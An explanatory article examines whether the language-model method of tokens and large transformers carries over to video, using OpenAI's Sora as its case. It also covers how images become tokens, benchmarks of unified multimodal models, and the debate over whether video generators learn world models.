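# Li Wei (立委) on multimodal models and OpenAI's Sora

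## Who Li Wei is and what Sora was

Li Wei is a computational linguist who has spent his career building software that analyses text. He writes about that work in Chinese under the pen name 立委 (Liwei). Sora was a model from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, that turned a written description into a short video. OpenAI first showed it in February 2024 and closed the product in April 2026. It built Sora partly with the method behind its language models, which is to cut the data into small units and train a very large network on a great many of them. It is natural for a linguist like Li Wei to ask whether that method also works for video.

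Li earned his doctorate in linguistics at Simon Fraser University in Canada in 2001. When he returned to speak to students in September 2015, he was chief scientist at Netbase and had worked in industry for more than 20 years, according to SFU's *Leveraging Linguistics* (2015). At Netbase he designed technology that mined social media for public opinion about companies and products, for clients such as Coca-Cola, Pizza Hut and Taco Bell. The university included him among its 50 inspiring alumni that year. He told the students that engineers can store and retrieve any amount of text, but that computational linguists are needed to build the applications that extract meaning from it. He had recruited linguists for such work himself.

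His writing for other practitioners appears on 52nlp, a Chinese blog about natural language processing (NLP), the field of getting computers to handle human language. One post there, *Overview of Natural Language Processing (NLP)* (Li, 2012), is the text of a talk he gave in English on 8 August 2012, with a preface in Chinese. He explained that he often gave such overviews, sometimes to train new staff and sometimes because friends had invited him to speak elsewhere in the industry. A listener had recorded this one and written it up. Li cut the sensitive parts, described the rest as roughly a white paper for the system whose development he led, and hoped newcomers would find it useful. The preface is chatty and a little self-mocking. He wrote that he had worked on NLP and thought about it all his life, so he talked about it the way other people talk about family matters.

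SFU did not mention the pen name. The evidence that the blogger is the Netbase scientist is the post itself, which presents 立委 and "Dr. Wei Li" as one person, and the match of name, title, field and seniority. This is good evidence, but several researchers are called Wei Li. The entry *Wei Li 0002* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, points to others with the name and lists the one at NetBase Solutions separately, as number 0003. Number 0002 is easy to confuse with him, having also earned a doctorate in Canada, at Waterloo in 2008, before working at Autodesk Research and Huawei. The pen name is also ambiguous, because in Taiwan 立委 is the everyday short form for a member of the legislature, so a Chinese headline that pairs it with AI may be about a politician.

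A search found no posts by Li on Sora or multimodal models, but it was incomplete and did not reach his personal site. He may well have written about both, but there is no available source for his views on either. His documented expertise up to 2015 is in text, not images or video.

### The basic terms

A token is one unit of the sequence that a model processes, such as a short word, part of a longer word or an encoded piece of an image. Tokenization converts data into such a sequence. The usual method for text is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair, so that a common word ends up as one token and a rare word as several. In *AToken*, Lu (2026) attributes much of the versatility of large language models to simple tokenizers like this one and to the design of the networks. Code, tables, documents and many languages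 all become the same sort of token, so a single model can learn from all of them.

Most language models learn by next-token prediction. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model to give the token that actually followed a higher probability. To produce text, the model picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. *Next Token Prediction Towards Multimodal Intelligence* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys how researchers have extended this training method from text to other kinds of data. A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data. By that definition Sora was multimodal, since it took in text and produced video.

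The transformer is the neural network design behind most large language models. For each token, the network calculates how much weight to give every other token, then blends in information from them according to those weights. Models that predict the next token restrict this to earlier tokens. The design is not tied to words, which is one reason researchers have found it easy to reuse.

A diffusion model generates an image or video by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, guided by the user's text. During training, developers add random noise to real images, and the network learns to estimate the original image. The model refines the whole image or clip at every step, unlike a language model, which generates one token at a time without revising earlier ones.

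Sora was a diffusion model whose network was a transformer. One system can use both because a transformer is a kind of network and diffusion is a way of generating output. Sora's tokens were spacetime patches, which are small blocks of compressed video.

### Sora from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI announced Sora on 15 February 2024 as a text-to-video model that could make clips up to a minute long. The company said it was teaching AI to understand and simulate the physical world in motion, with the aim of training models that help people solve problems requiring real-world interaction. The sample prompts were long and specific. One asked for a stylish woman in a black leather jacket and a long red dress, walking down a Tokyo street whose wet surface mirrored the neon signs. Another asked for woolly mammoths crossing a snowy meadow in mid-afternoon light.

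The length of Sora's clips struck people first. Xinmin Weekly's *Sora 是不是横空出世？* (2024) reported in early March that most earlier systems produced three or four seconds of video, and that Google's VideoPoet had impressed the industry in December 2023 by reaching ten. Sora could produce up to 60 seconds. The magazine ranked it as the most stunning of three AI events around the Chinese New Year, ahead of a new version of Google's Gemini that accepted more than a million tokens of input. It said earlier clips were short largely because the models couldn't work out what should happen next in a scene. It praised the Tokyo clip because the woman stayed recognisably the same person throughout, but noted that her feet twisted unnaturally in a few frames.

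Alongside the clips, OpenAI published a technical report, "Video generation models as world simulators". Its section headings, reproduced in the Chinese translation *VGM之Sora*, include turning visual data into patches, compressing video with a network, and scaling transformers for video generation. The report gave little detail, and commentary in *Sora专辑*, a Chinese repost of the full text, suggested that OpenAI had kept it vague to prevent copying. According to the commentary, Sora was new mainly in its scale. Rival video systems still followed a small-model approach and predicted each frame from the one before, while OpenAI had gathered a huge quantity of video, labelled it with a multimodal model, converted every format into the same kind of patch, and trained a network large enough for new abilities to emerge. This is an outsider's reconstruction, but it fits the emphasis of the report's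 headings.

Commentators disagreed about how much Sora had learned of the world. David Friedberg claimed on the All-In Podcast that it had "learned physics, on its own". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *No, Sora has not "learned physics"* that it was at best a semi-reliable guide to how the world looks. Sora reached the public only on 9 December 2024, when OpenAI opened it to paying ChatGPT users in the United States and Canada, according to Wikipedia's article *Sora (text-to-video model)*. For almost ten months before that, most commentators had limited evidence, judging the model by clips that OpenAI had selected and a report that left out much of the method.

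Sora 2 followed on 30 September 2025, with synchronised dialogue and sound effects and an app with social features. At first it was available only to selected users in the same two countries. In the launch post, *Sora 2 is here*, OpenAI called the original model "the GPT‑1 moment for video", after its first GPT language model. It meant that video generation had begun to look workable, and that simple behaviours such as object permanence (things continue to exist while out of sight) had emerged as OpenAI put more computing power into training. It likened Sora 2 to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. OpenAI said that when a basketball player misses a shot, earlier video models might move the ball into the hoop anyway because the prompt had asked for a basket, whereas in Sora 2 it would bounce off the backboard. The comparison with the GPT series is OpenAI's own and isn't based on a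 measurement, but it shows that the company expected video models to improve as language models had.

Three members of the team, Bill Peebles, Thomas Dimson and Rohan Sahai, made a similar case on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. They linked object permanence and the model's handling of physics to its use of space-time tokens, and talked about world simulation as a goal beyond video. They also claimed that work that used to take film-makers months now took days.

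On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down, and it closed the product on 26 April, less than seven months after launching Sora 2. Fudan University's *After the Wave* (2026) attributes the decision to operating costs, stronger competition and a change in the company's priorities, and concludes that heavy spending and broad expansion do not necessarily bring lasting returns. These commercial reasons do not show whether the training method taught the model anything about the physical world, and a cheaper or better-funded successor could use the same method.

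## How images and video become tokens

A language model can learn from anything that comes as a sequence of tokens, so extending the method to pictures depends on whether engineers can turn a picture into such a sequence without losing what matters. Wu (2024), writing in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao nine days after OpenAI announced Sora, argued that text, image and video generators all work by combining their smallest units into something meaningful. Words make a sentence, small blocks of an image make a picture, and blocks of space and time make a video. Wu likened this to the work of the Tang poet Lu Yanrang, who wrote of twisting off several whiskers while settling on a single word. The comparison with writing is weakest on the choice of unit, because engineers had to invent the image block, or patch, while languages already have words.

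### Continuous patches in Sora

OpenAI drew the same parallel in its technical report, which *Sora专辑* reposted. It attributed part of the success of language models to tokens and presented visual patches as the equivalent for images and video. According to the copy on WaytoAGI, a Chinese AI community site, one network compresses the raw video in space and time into a smaller grid of numbers, known as a latent representation. OpenAI cuts this grid into spacetime patches, which serve as the transformer's tokens. Sora generates new video in the compressed form, and a decoder converts the result back into pixels. A still image counts as a video with one frame, so OpenAI could train on images as well as videos of different lengths, shapes and resolutions.

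A worked example shows the quantities involved. It is only illustrative, because OpenAI did not publish Sora's settings. It also released no code, parameter count or recipe for the training data, according to a set of reading notes titled *Sora Technical Report*. Take ten seconds of video at 24 frames a second and 512 × 512 pixels, which is 240 frames. Compressing it 4 times in time leaves 60 steps. Compressing it 8 times along each side leaves a 64 × 64 grid at each step, and cutting that grid into 2 × 2 patches leaves 32 × 32 of them. The total is

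60 × 32 × 32 = 61,440 tokens.

Each token covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels for a sixth of a second. The ten-second clip comes to about 61,000 tokens, enough for a short novel in English. Without the compression, 2 × 2 patches of raw pixels would produce 15.7 million tokens, 256 times as many. Reducing the number of tokens matters because every token in a transformer can draw on every other, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens. The compressed clip has about 3.8 billion pairs. A one-minute clip at the same settings would have 6 times the tokens and 36 times the pairs.

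Sora's patches hold continuous values. If the compressed grid had, say, 16 numbers at each point, a patch would be a list of 64 numbers, each of which could fall anywhere in a range. There is no fixed list of possible patches, so the network cannot give each one a probability, as a language model does with its vocabulary. Diffusion gets around this. With *x* for the patches of a real video and *ε* for the noise that developers add in training,

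noisy patches = *a·x* + *b·ε*

The numbers *a* and *b* set how much video and how much noise the mixture contains. The network estimates the noise *ε*, and training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. Estimating the noise also gives an estimate of the clean video, because subtracting the noise from the mixture leaves the video.

To make a new video, Sora started from a grid of random patches, and the size of the grid set the size of the video. In the example, Sora would sharpen all 61,440 patches at once, and the end of the clip could influence the beginning while both were still rough.

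### Discrete codes

Other developers turn images into discrete tokens, like those of text, using a codebook, a numbered list of vectors learned in training. An encoder turns each small region of the image into a vector *z*, and the tokenizer replaces *z* with the nearest vector in the codebook, *e*ₖ. The number *k* is the token. The image becomes a sequence of whole numbers, which a transformer can predict one at a time, as it does words. The probability of the whole image is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. To display the image, a decoder looks up the vectors and reconstructs the image from them.

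Turning pictures into tokens is attractive because they can then share one network, one vocabulary and one training objective with words. *Beyond Text*, from the University of Waterloo's Multicom Lab, argues that next-token prediction suits any data that can form a sequence. It points out that image and video compression has long relied on a related idea, predicting parts of a picture from other parts to avoid storing the same information twice.

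Rounding *z* to *e*ₖ discards the difference between them, called the quantization error, and the decoder can only guess at what was lost. With a codebook of 8,192 (2¹³) entries, a token carries 13 bits, while a square of 16 × 16 pixels in ordinary 24-bit colour takes up 6,144. Much of that is redundant, but small print and fine texture can easily be lost. Ant Ling, the model team of the Chinese company Ant Group, blames quantization errors for poorer images and poorer understanding of images. Ge (2025) similarly says in *Divot* that discrete video tokens make it easier for a language model to generate video but harm its understanding. Both were presenting their own continuous tokenizers, so they had a reason to stress the drawbacks of discrete ones.

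In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Sander Dieleman, who works on Google DeepMind's image and video models, said that diffusion is the prevailing approach to generating images, video and sound, while next-token prediction is dominant for language. Both fields use transformers, but the hope that one way of generating would cover everything had not come true.

Some researchers combine language models with diffusion models. In *The Best of Both Worlds* (Yin, 2025), a language model first generates a short sequence of discrete tokens that sets a video's main content, and a diffusion model then fills in the visual detail. Next-token prediction thus handles the part of the task that most resembles language. The design rests on an argument from information theory that a small number of bits describing the content gets a picture roughly right, and most of the remaining bits go on detail.

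### How far the analogy with language holds

The analogy with text has held up best in the engineering. Once video is a sequence of tokens, developers can use a network design they already know how to scale and train it on material in many formats. Video tokens themselves are much less like text tokens.

Text tokenization is normally reversible, so joining the tokens gives back the original text. The image tokenizers described above, both continuous and discrete, discard information before the main model receives any input. The information lost depends on their developers' choices, and further training of the main model cannot recover it.

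Words also carry meaning in a way that patches don't. The word "elephant" narrows down what a sentence is about, whatever surrounds it. A grey square of 16 × 16 pixels might belong to an elephant, a road or a cloud, and an object's outline rarely follows the edges of the patches. Byte-pair encoding also produces fragments with no meaning of their own, though, and language models use context to interpret them. Transformers can do the same with patches. But text fragments add up to words that a writer chose because they mattered, while a video records every leaf in front of the camera. A video model therefore has to use much of its capacity on details that a writer would leave out.

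Images also differ from text in that their patches have no natural order. Predicting an image token by token requires imposing one, often row by row, so the model must fix the top of the picture before it has generated the bottom, a problem that diffusion avoids.

A regular grid also gives an empty sky as many tokens as a crowd filling the same area. Byte-pair encoding uses fewer tokens for text by giving a common string a single token. Zhang (2025) applies this method to images in *Unified Multimodal Understanding via Byte Pair Visual Encoding*, so visual codes that often occur together can merge into a larger unit. This brings visual tokens a little closer to words. However, the most frequent patterns may be stretches of sky or wall, so frequency alone won't produce units that match objects.

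### Whether one model gains from doing both

Researchers call a model unified if it can both answer questions about images and generate them. They hope each ability will improve the other. A model that knows how a bicycle works should draw one better, and a model that can draw should be able to solve a visual puzzle by sketching. OpenAI pursued the first of these benefits in March 2025, when it built image generation into its chat model GPT-4o. It reported in *Introducing 4o image generation* (2025) that it had trained the model jointly on online images and text, and that the model could use its general knowledge and the conversation so far when making a picture.

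*RealUnify* (Shi, Dong and colleagues, September 2025) tested both halves on 12 unified models, 11 of them open-source, and 6 specialized baselines. Of its 1,000 questions, 600 require the model to work something out before drawing, such as doing a calculation or tracing what a piece of code would output. The other 400 are questions about images for which drawing ought to help, such as reading a picture that has been cut up and shuffled, following a series of colour changes, picking out small details or finding a route through a maze.

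The researchers asked the questions directly and, where a model allowed it, also in two explicit steps. For the drawing tasks, the model first solved the problem in words and then drew the answer. For the image questions, it first produced a helpful picture and then used it to answer. If two steps worked better than one, the model probably had the necessary abilities but failed to combine them unprompted. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

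| Model | Drawing tasks, direct | Drawing tasks, two steps | Image questions, direct | Image questions, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL (unified, open) | 32.7 | 47.7 | 39.3 | 35.8 |
| Ovis-U1 (unified, open) | 31.2 | 39.3 | 39.0 | 29.5 |
| OneCAT (unified, open) | 37.5 | 39.0 | 31.3 | 29.3 |
| UniPic2 (unified, open) | 37.5 | 40.5 | 24.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (unified, closed) | 63.0 | – | 31.8 | – |
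| Gemini 2.5 Pro (understanding baseline) | – | – | 54.8 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-Image-1 | – | 72.7 | – | 31.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored the generated images by answering a checklist of questions about each one. Four human experts gave slightly lower scores but ranked the four models they checked in the same order, so Gemini's scores seem reliable enough for comparing models.

When BAGEL solved the problems in words before drawing, its score rose from 7 to 40 on the code tasks and from 46 to 74 on questions of world knowledge. Shi and colleagues conclude that unified models have the knowledge but can't use it while drawing. This explanation is convincing for BAGEL and plausible for Ovis-U1. The other nine open models gained less than four points each, and a lack of ability explains their low scores at least as well.

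On the image questions, all eight models that could draw first and then answer did worse on average that way than when they answered directly. Combining the strongest specialists did not change this. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.8 by itself and 31.8 when it answered from pictures made by GPT-Image-1.

The results varied by task. Reassembling a shuffled picture before answering helped six of the eight models. The heavy losses were on questions about small details, where Ovis-U1's score fell from 60 to 31. Redrawing a picture cannot add true detail, and if the tokens have lost some, the new picture will be worse evidence than the original. The benchmark doesn't separate the tokenizer's errors from those of the rest of the model, but one would expect this pattern from lossy tokens.

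The best specialized image generator scored 62.2 on the drawing tasks, practically the same as the closed unified model's 63.0. This comparison can't show whether unification itself helps, because the two models come from different companies and also differ in size and training data. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), which covers more than 30 models, controls for these differences better by comparing unified models with the understanding-only models they were built from. The unified versions generally do worse on standard understanding tasks, so adding image generation seems to have weakened their understanding.

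So far, understanding appears to help generation more than the reverse. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) measures how accurately models answer in text and with images. Understanding-only models again beat unified ones at comprehension, but closed unified models beat generation-only models at generation. The gap between a model's two scores widens at first as models improve, then narrows once they are fairly capable, so some of the imbalance may be temporary. The models from 2025 are old by current standards, and their scores are a poor guide to what today's best systems can do.

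### Tokenizers for both purposes

Part of the difficulty is that recognising an image and redrawing it favour different tokens. A model can recognise dogs more easily if all dogs get similar tokens, but to redraw a particular dog it needs tokens that record its fur. In *UniWeTok*, Zhuang, Ai and colleagues describe these demands as conflicting and add that the tokens must also be easy for a model to generate.

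One solution is to give each region two representations, one for understanding and one for generation. Ant Ling objects that this is slow and complicated when a user edits an image over several turns, because the model has to convert back and forth between the two. Its MingTok tokenizer uses a single continuous representation for understanding, generating and editing, and Ming-UniVision, the model built on it, still works by next-token prediction. A developer can therefore use continuous values without adopting Sora's method of removing noise from a whole clip at once.

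Zhuang and colleagues keep discrete codes but use a codebook of 2¹²⁸ entries, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Each token consists of 128 yes-or-no values, nearly ten times the information in a token from a codebook of 8,192 entries. This can reduce quantization error, but it also makes the codebook less like a vocabulary. No model could hold a separate probability for every entry, and hardly any exact code would recur often enough for a model to learn it as it learns a word.

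AToken extends the idea of a shared tokenizer to images, video and three-dimensional objects. Lu reports that it reaches 82.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming what a picture contains, and scores 0.21 on a measure of how far reconstructed images differ statistically from the originals, where zero is perfect. For 3D objects, its recognition accuracy is 90.9%. For video, it retrieves the right clip from a description 40.2% of the time, but this is a different task from naming an object, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that video is harder. The image scores are good evidence that one set of tokens can hold both the gist of a picture and its detail. Testing whether a model trained on such tokens understands better because it can also generate would require a before-and-after comparison like the one in *UniG2U-Bench*.

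## Whether video models learn to simulate the world

Good tokens give a video model something to learn from, but they don't settle what it learns. In 2024 Sora's supporters argued that it had begun to learn how the physical world works, and some concluded that general AI was close. Their argument has five steps:

1. To predict video well, a model has to keep track of objects, space and motion.
2. In Sora's videos, objects mostly persist and move as they do in life.
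3. Sora has therefore learned part of how the world works.
4. More data and computing power will extend what such models learn.
5. Video is therefore a route to general AI, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.

Few people defended all five. An event announcement from the University of Southern California (USC) asserted the first three outright, saying that video generators need a nuanced understanding of how objects behave to produce realistic clips. OpenAI's technical report went as far as the fourth step, calling the scaling of video models a promising path to general-purpose simulators of the physical world. Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the Chinese security company 360, went straight to the fifth. The blog post *文生视频大模型* (February 2024) quotes him as saying that Sora had cut the wait for general AI from ten years to one. It is unknown which steps Li Wei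 would accept, so the arguments for and against them have to come from other people.

### What Sora's clips showed

OpenAI's evidence was a set of regularities that nobody had programmed in. As the camera moved, people and scenery shifted together as they would in three dimensions. A dog hidden by passers-by was often still there when they had gone. A painter's brush left strokes that stayed on the canvas, and a man eating a burger left bite marks. OpenAI also showed clips made from the same prompts with a base level of training compute, 4 times as much and 32 times as much, and the clips improved markedly as compute increased. In the same report, OpenAI admitted that Sora modelled many basic interactions badly, such as glass shattering, and that food did not always change when someone ate it.

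Xiao Yanghua, a professor at Fudan University, told Xinmin Weekly that traditional models capture only simple, linear relationships and struggle with phenomena like the flow of liquids, whereas Sora could already model complex phenomena very realistically. The magazine was discussing a clip of two ships sailing in a cup of coffee. The clip is striking because no such footage can exist, so the model must have combined what it had learned about ships, storms and cups. But its accuracy is hard to check, because few viewers know how coffee would behave around a ship that size, and a liquid can look realistic without moving as a real one would.

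Marcus pointed to clips in which chairs levitated, a basketball passed through the rim and exploded, and people abruptly changed size. He compared Sora with a physics engine, the software that moves objects in a video game. An engine keeps a list of objects and their positions, calculates where each will be a moment later, and then draws the picture. An object stays on the list even when something hides it. Sora had no such list, so its objects could vanish or multiply. The comparison explains the errors well, but it doesn't rule out that Sora learned something about objects. A network could represent objects imperfectly in its internal numbers without keeping an explicit list, and it would then probably be right often but make strange errors.

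The two sides were partly talking about different abilities. A video of a ball rolling off a table looks right if viewers find the fall plausible. Predicting a real fall correctly is harder. Given the opening frames of a real roll, perhaps one faster than any in the training data, the model has to show the ball landing where it actually landed. To predict the results of actions, the model must also show where the ball would land if someone pushed it harder or put a hand in the way. A robot needs to predict what its own push will do, but a convincing video is enough for a film-maker.

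OpenAI's selected clips show how realistic generated video can look, but they are little evidence of how well the model predicts events, because a clip made from a written prompt has no real event to compare it with. Video models also had trouble keeping the appearance of things consistent. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes a typical failure, in which a dog runs behind a love seat and loses its collar, and the love seat has become a sofa by the time the camera returns.

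### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known case against Sora as a world model in posts on X within about a week of its announcement. He argued that many videos would fit any given prompt, and a generator succeeds by producing just one of them. A real scene has far fewer plausible continuations, he argued, and producing a representative range of them is much harder, especially when they must reflect a particular action.

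The best reply is based on how Sora was trained. Viewers may accept any plausible clip, but in training the network had to recover the specific clip a camera had recorded, and any difference counted as an error. Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, argued on X that a model must learn some implicit version of three-dimensional geometry and physical rules to do this accurately, much as a language model has to learn something about programming to write working code. This is a good argument that training rewards such learning, but it doesn't show whether the network learns a general rule or many particular cases, since either would reduce the error on familiar material.

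LeCun also thought generating pixels was wasteful. An agent deciding whether to cross a road needs to predict the cars but not the leaves on the trees. He preferred to predict an abstract summary that omits irrelevant detail, which is the idea behind his JEPA models (joint-embedding predictive architectures). He had been promoting this alternative for some time, and in June 2023 he told a Beijing conference that large language models were a dead end.

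LeCun saw a lot of confusion about what a world model is, and posted his own definition. In his notation, *x*ₜ is what the system observes at time *t*, *s*ₜ is its estimate of the state of the world, *a*ₜ is an action it might take, and *z*ₜ stands for whatever it can't know. A world model then calculates

*h*ₜ = Enc(*x*ₜ)

*s*ₜ₊₁ = Pred(*h*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *z*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The encoder, Enc, condenses the observation into a summary *h*ₜ. The predictor, Pred, combines this summary with the earlier estimate and the proposed action to predict the next state. Varying *z*ₜ produces the range of possible outcomes, such as the ball bouncing left or right. Developers train both parts on records of what the system saw, what it did and what it saw next. They also have to stop the encoder from producing the same summary for every input, which would make prediction trivial.

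By this definition, Sora lacked the action *a*ₜ. The prompt described the whole clip in advance, so a user could write "a hand pushes the ball" but couldn't push the ball halfway through and see what followed. This was a fair objection to calling Sora a complete world model, though it didn't show that Sora had learned nothing about how balls move. In *再写一篇关于sora及世界模型的吧* ("One more post about Sora and world models"), written on 22 February 2024, an anonymous blogger granted that LeCun had a point, but compared everyone looking for a path to general AI to ignorant children trying one experiment after another. A panel in Beijing, organised by the non-profit science platform The Intellectual and translated by ChinaTalk, also discussed whether Sora understands physics, along with the bottlenecks facing China's AI industry.

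Peike Li, a different writer from Li Wei, thinks several of these disputes are the same one. His blog asks whether a model has to represent the world correctly to produce the right output, and applies the question to pixel versus abstract prediction, Sora's grasp of physics, and language models. His answer in all three cases is "not automatically" and not yet. On this view, the argument is weakest between its second and third steps. Good clips are evidence that a model has learned something, but we can tell what it has learned only by changing the conditions.

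### Tests of physical prediction

For *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (November 2024), researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, deliberately changed the conditions. They built a simulator of simple two-dimensional shapes that obeyed known laws of motion, with balls that moved at constant speed, fell in a curve or collided. They trained diffusion models of several sizes on up to 3 million of these videos, gave each model the opening frames of a new one, and measured how far the speeds in its continuation differed from the correct ones. Because they knew the law behind every video, they didn't have to rely on viewers' impressions.

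They tested three situations. In the in-distribution test, the balls had sizes and speeds within the range used in training, and the models predicted almost perfectly. In the out-of-distribution test, the balls had sizes or speeds outside that range. For example, training speeds ran from 1 to 4 units, while test speeds were below 0.8 or above 4.5. The errors were about ten times as large, and neither bigger models nor more data fixed them.

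The third test used familiar objects in new combinations. Each scene contained four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 possible sets. The researchers kept 10 sets for testing and trained on some or all of the other 60. When they increased the number of sets used for training from 6 to 60, the share of test videos that human judges found physically abnormal fell from 67% to 10%. More varied training data helped a great deal as long as the model was recombining things it had seen.

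Further experiments suggested why extrapolation failed. After training on only slow and fast balls, a model given a ball of medium speed tended to shift it towards one of the speeds in its training data. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model given a blue ball turned it into a blue square. The models seemed to copy the most similar training example, matching first by colour, then by size, speed and shape. This suggests they had not learned the law of constant motion, which does not depend on colour.

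The study is strong evidence that a video model can reproduce physics very well in familiar cases without having learned the underlying law. It is weaker evidence about Sora, because the models tested were small and trained only on coloured shapes, without language or the variety of real footage. For a model trained on much of the world's video, fewer situations would fall outside the training data, and the third test suggests that it could handle many new combinations of familiar things. That may be enough for making films, but it is less reassuring for a robot that has to cope with something very unusual.

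In *Towards World Simulator*, Meng, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested text-to-video models with 160 prompts covering 27 physical laws. Other AI models scored the videos, and their scores agreed closely with human judgments. The video models struggled, and Meng and colleagues concluded that neither making them larger nor rewording the prompts would fully solve the problem, particularly for scenes with a lot of movement. This counts against the fourth step in its simplest form, in which scale alone is enough. However, the prompts tested whether the videos looked physically sensible, and developers have since released several generations of better models.

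The most encouraging evidence came from Google DeepMind. In *Video Models Are Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners*, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) gave the video model Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, and treated the video it generated as its answer. "Zero-shot" means that the model had no training or examples for the particular task. Veo 3 could outline objects, detect edges, show how a tool would be used and solve simple visual puzzles. One puzzle was to move a marker through a maze to the exit without crossing a wall. Given ten attempts at each maze on a 5 × 5 grid, Veo 3 solved 78% of them, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2.

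Progress on that scale between two versions supports the claim that better training extends what video models can do. It also makes it hard to argue that they learn only surface texture, because a route through a maze depends on how the paths connect. Allowing ten attempts weakens the result, since success meant that at least one video was right, and a robot would need to know which one. The maze test also provides little evidence about physical law. Veo 3 could be good at spatial reasoning and still be bad at extrapolating the speed of a ball, so these results don't contradict ByteDance's.

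*WorldSimBench*, by Qin, Shi and colleagues, uses human preferences to rate how video models' output looks. It also tests how well the models predict the results of actions, by converting their videos into control signals for a simulated car, a robot arm and an agent in a game-like world. If a video shows a gripper closing on a cup, the resulting commands should make a gripper pick one up. A beautiful video can fail the second test because the gripper passes slightly to one side of the cup, an error that a viewer would hardly notice.

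### What counts as a world model in 2026

By 2026 the term "world model" had spread to companies in video, driving and robotics, and researchers were complaining about it. An October article about the computer scientist Li Fei-Fei, 钛媒体's *李飞飞不等了*, opens by calling the term overused. Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (2026) uses it broadly, for systems that aim to simulate the physical world or a useful approximation of it. Many specialists want a stricter definition, and they most often add action as a requirement.

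The headline of 网易's *对话 IDEA 张磊* (2026) quotes Zhang Lei of IDEA, a research institute in Shenzhen, as saying that a model without actions as an input is not a world model. The technology blogger 歪睿老哥 (2026), in *世界模型不是更大的多模态大模型*, agrees that realistic video isn't enough. He expects a world model to take an observation and a possible action and work out how the world will develop, which outcomes are possible and what to do to reach a goal. He calls this closed-loop prediction because the result of each action becomes the starting point for choosing the next.

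Wang Zhongyuan heads the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute that builds its own world models. In *对话智源王仲远*, an interview by 董雨晴 (2026), he said that a language model predicts the next token, while a world model has to predict the next physical state. He asked for physical correctness, effects that can be traced to actions, consistency over long periods and the ability to generalise. He pointed out that a video model will generate a flock of flying pigs, and that a robot relying on such a model might treat running up walls as possible. The example shows that following a prompt and predicting an event are different goals, though it is a little unfair, since a user who asks for flying pigs wants them, and a model could encode the fact that pigs don't fly and still draw them flying. BAAI sorts existing work into four approaches and finds fault with each.

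| Approach | Examples | BAAI's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Models that link images to text or to robot actions | They learn the world as language describes it, without the physical consequences |
| Pixels | Sora, ByteDance's Seedance | They learn the world as pixels describe it |
| 3D structure | Marble, from Li Fei-Fei's company World Labs | Rebuilding a space is not understanding it, and shape is not physical state |
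| Visual representations | LeCun's JEPA models | Changes in a compressed representation are not physical laws |

BAAI is trying to combine the language and visual-representation approaches, so its objections also support its own plan. The last row applies LeCun's criticism to his own approach. Dropping the pixels saves effort, but an abstract summary can miss the physics just as a picture can. Wang's evidence is a set of early demonstrations from Physis-v0.1. In one, an object moves away and later returns, and a clock still shows the right amount of elapsed time. This is a sensible test, though a demonstration chosen by the developer has the same weakness as OpenAI's clips in 2024.

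Others see video generators as a partial form of world model. In *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence*, Yue, Huang and colleagues (2025) divide such a generator into an implicit world model, which represents how things behave, and a renderer, which turns that representation into pictures. They expect the field to progress towards real-time interaction and planning. Zhu Jun's team in China also treats this as a matter of degree. According to 机器之心's *世界模型到底是什么* (2026), the team defines a general world model by its ability to understand, imagine and act, and sets out five levels of development. It says existing systems have begun to reach the first three levels, but the top two require a breakthrough.

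Whether Sora learned "part of how the world works" depends on what that phrase means. If it means picking up regularities in how things look and move, Sora clearly did so, and the third step holds. If it means learning general laws, ByteDance's results are a reason for doubt. If it means predicting what an action will do, Sora was not built for that. Much of the argument in 2024 came from people interpreting the claim differently.

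The stricter definitions matter more for the fourth step, because they change which data developers need. 歪睿老哥 points out that public videos show someone reaching for a cup but contain no record of the action itself, and he would also want data on force, contact and depth. More ordinary video won't supply these directly, though a model may still learn most of what it needs from such video. Zhu's team trained its robot model Motus2 on data that included about 130,000 hours of human activity filmed from the person's own viewpoint and just over 100 hours of recorded robot movements. 机器之心 reports that a robot can use the model to rehearse the consequences of an action and improve. If that approach works, a model could learn how the world moves mainly from video, and need much less experience to connect what it has seen with its own actions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates a world that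 responds to the user in real time, also shows that developers can add interaction while still generating pixels.

### From video to general AI

The fifth step is the least secure. Zhou forecast general AI within a year, but it had not arrived when that year ended in February 2025. Chinese academics disagreed about the prospect. *Sora作为"世界模拟器"*, a media studies paper, calls Sora a milestone and a sign that the technical route to general AI was moving faster from theory to practice. *从"世界模拟器"可以走向通用人工智能吗?*, a more philosophical paper, asks whether a world simulator can lead to general AI at all. It argues that generative models process units of information and the logical relations between meanings without truly understanding how the world works, and that they are still poor at counterfactual reasoning, or working out what would have happened if something had been different. The second point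 is more useful because researchers can test it. Asking what would have happened if nobody had pushed the ball is much the same as asking for the result of a different action.

A model that passed such tests would have shown only that it can predict physical events. General AI also needs mathematics, law, conversation and much else that video records poorly. Wang's plan for BAAI reflects this, moving from language models through multimodal models to world models. Its goal is what he calls physical AGI, a system that can work in factories, hotels and homes. He says language models already create great value in writing and programming but are almost powerless in physical settings. On this view, a general system would need both text and video, because video supplies something that text lacks.

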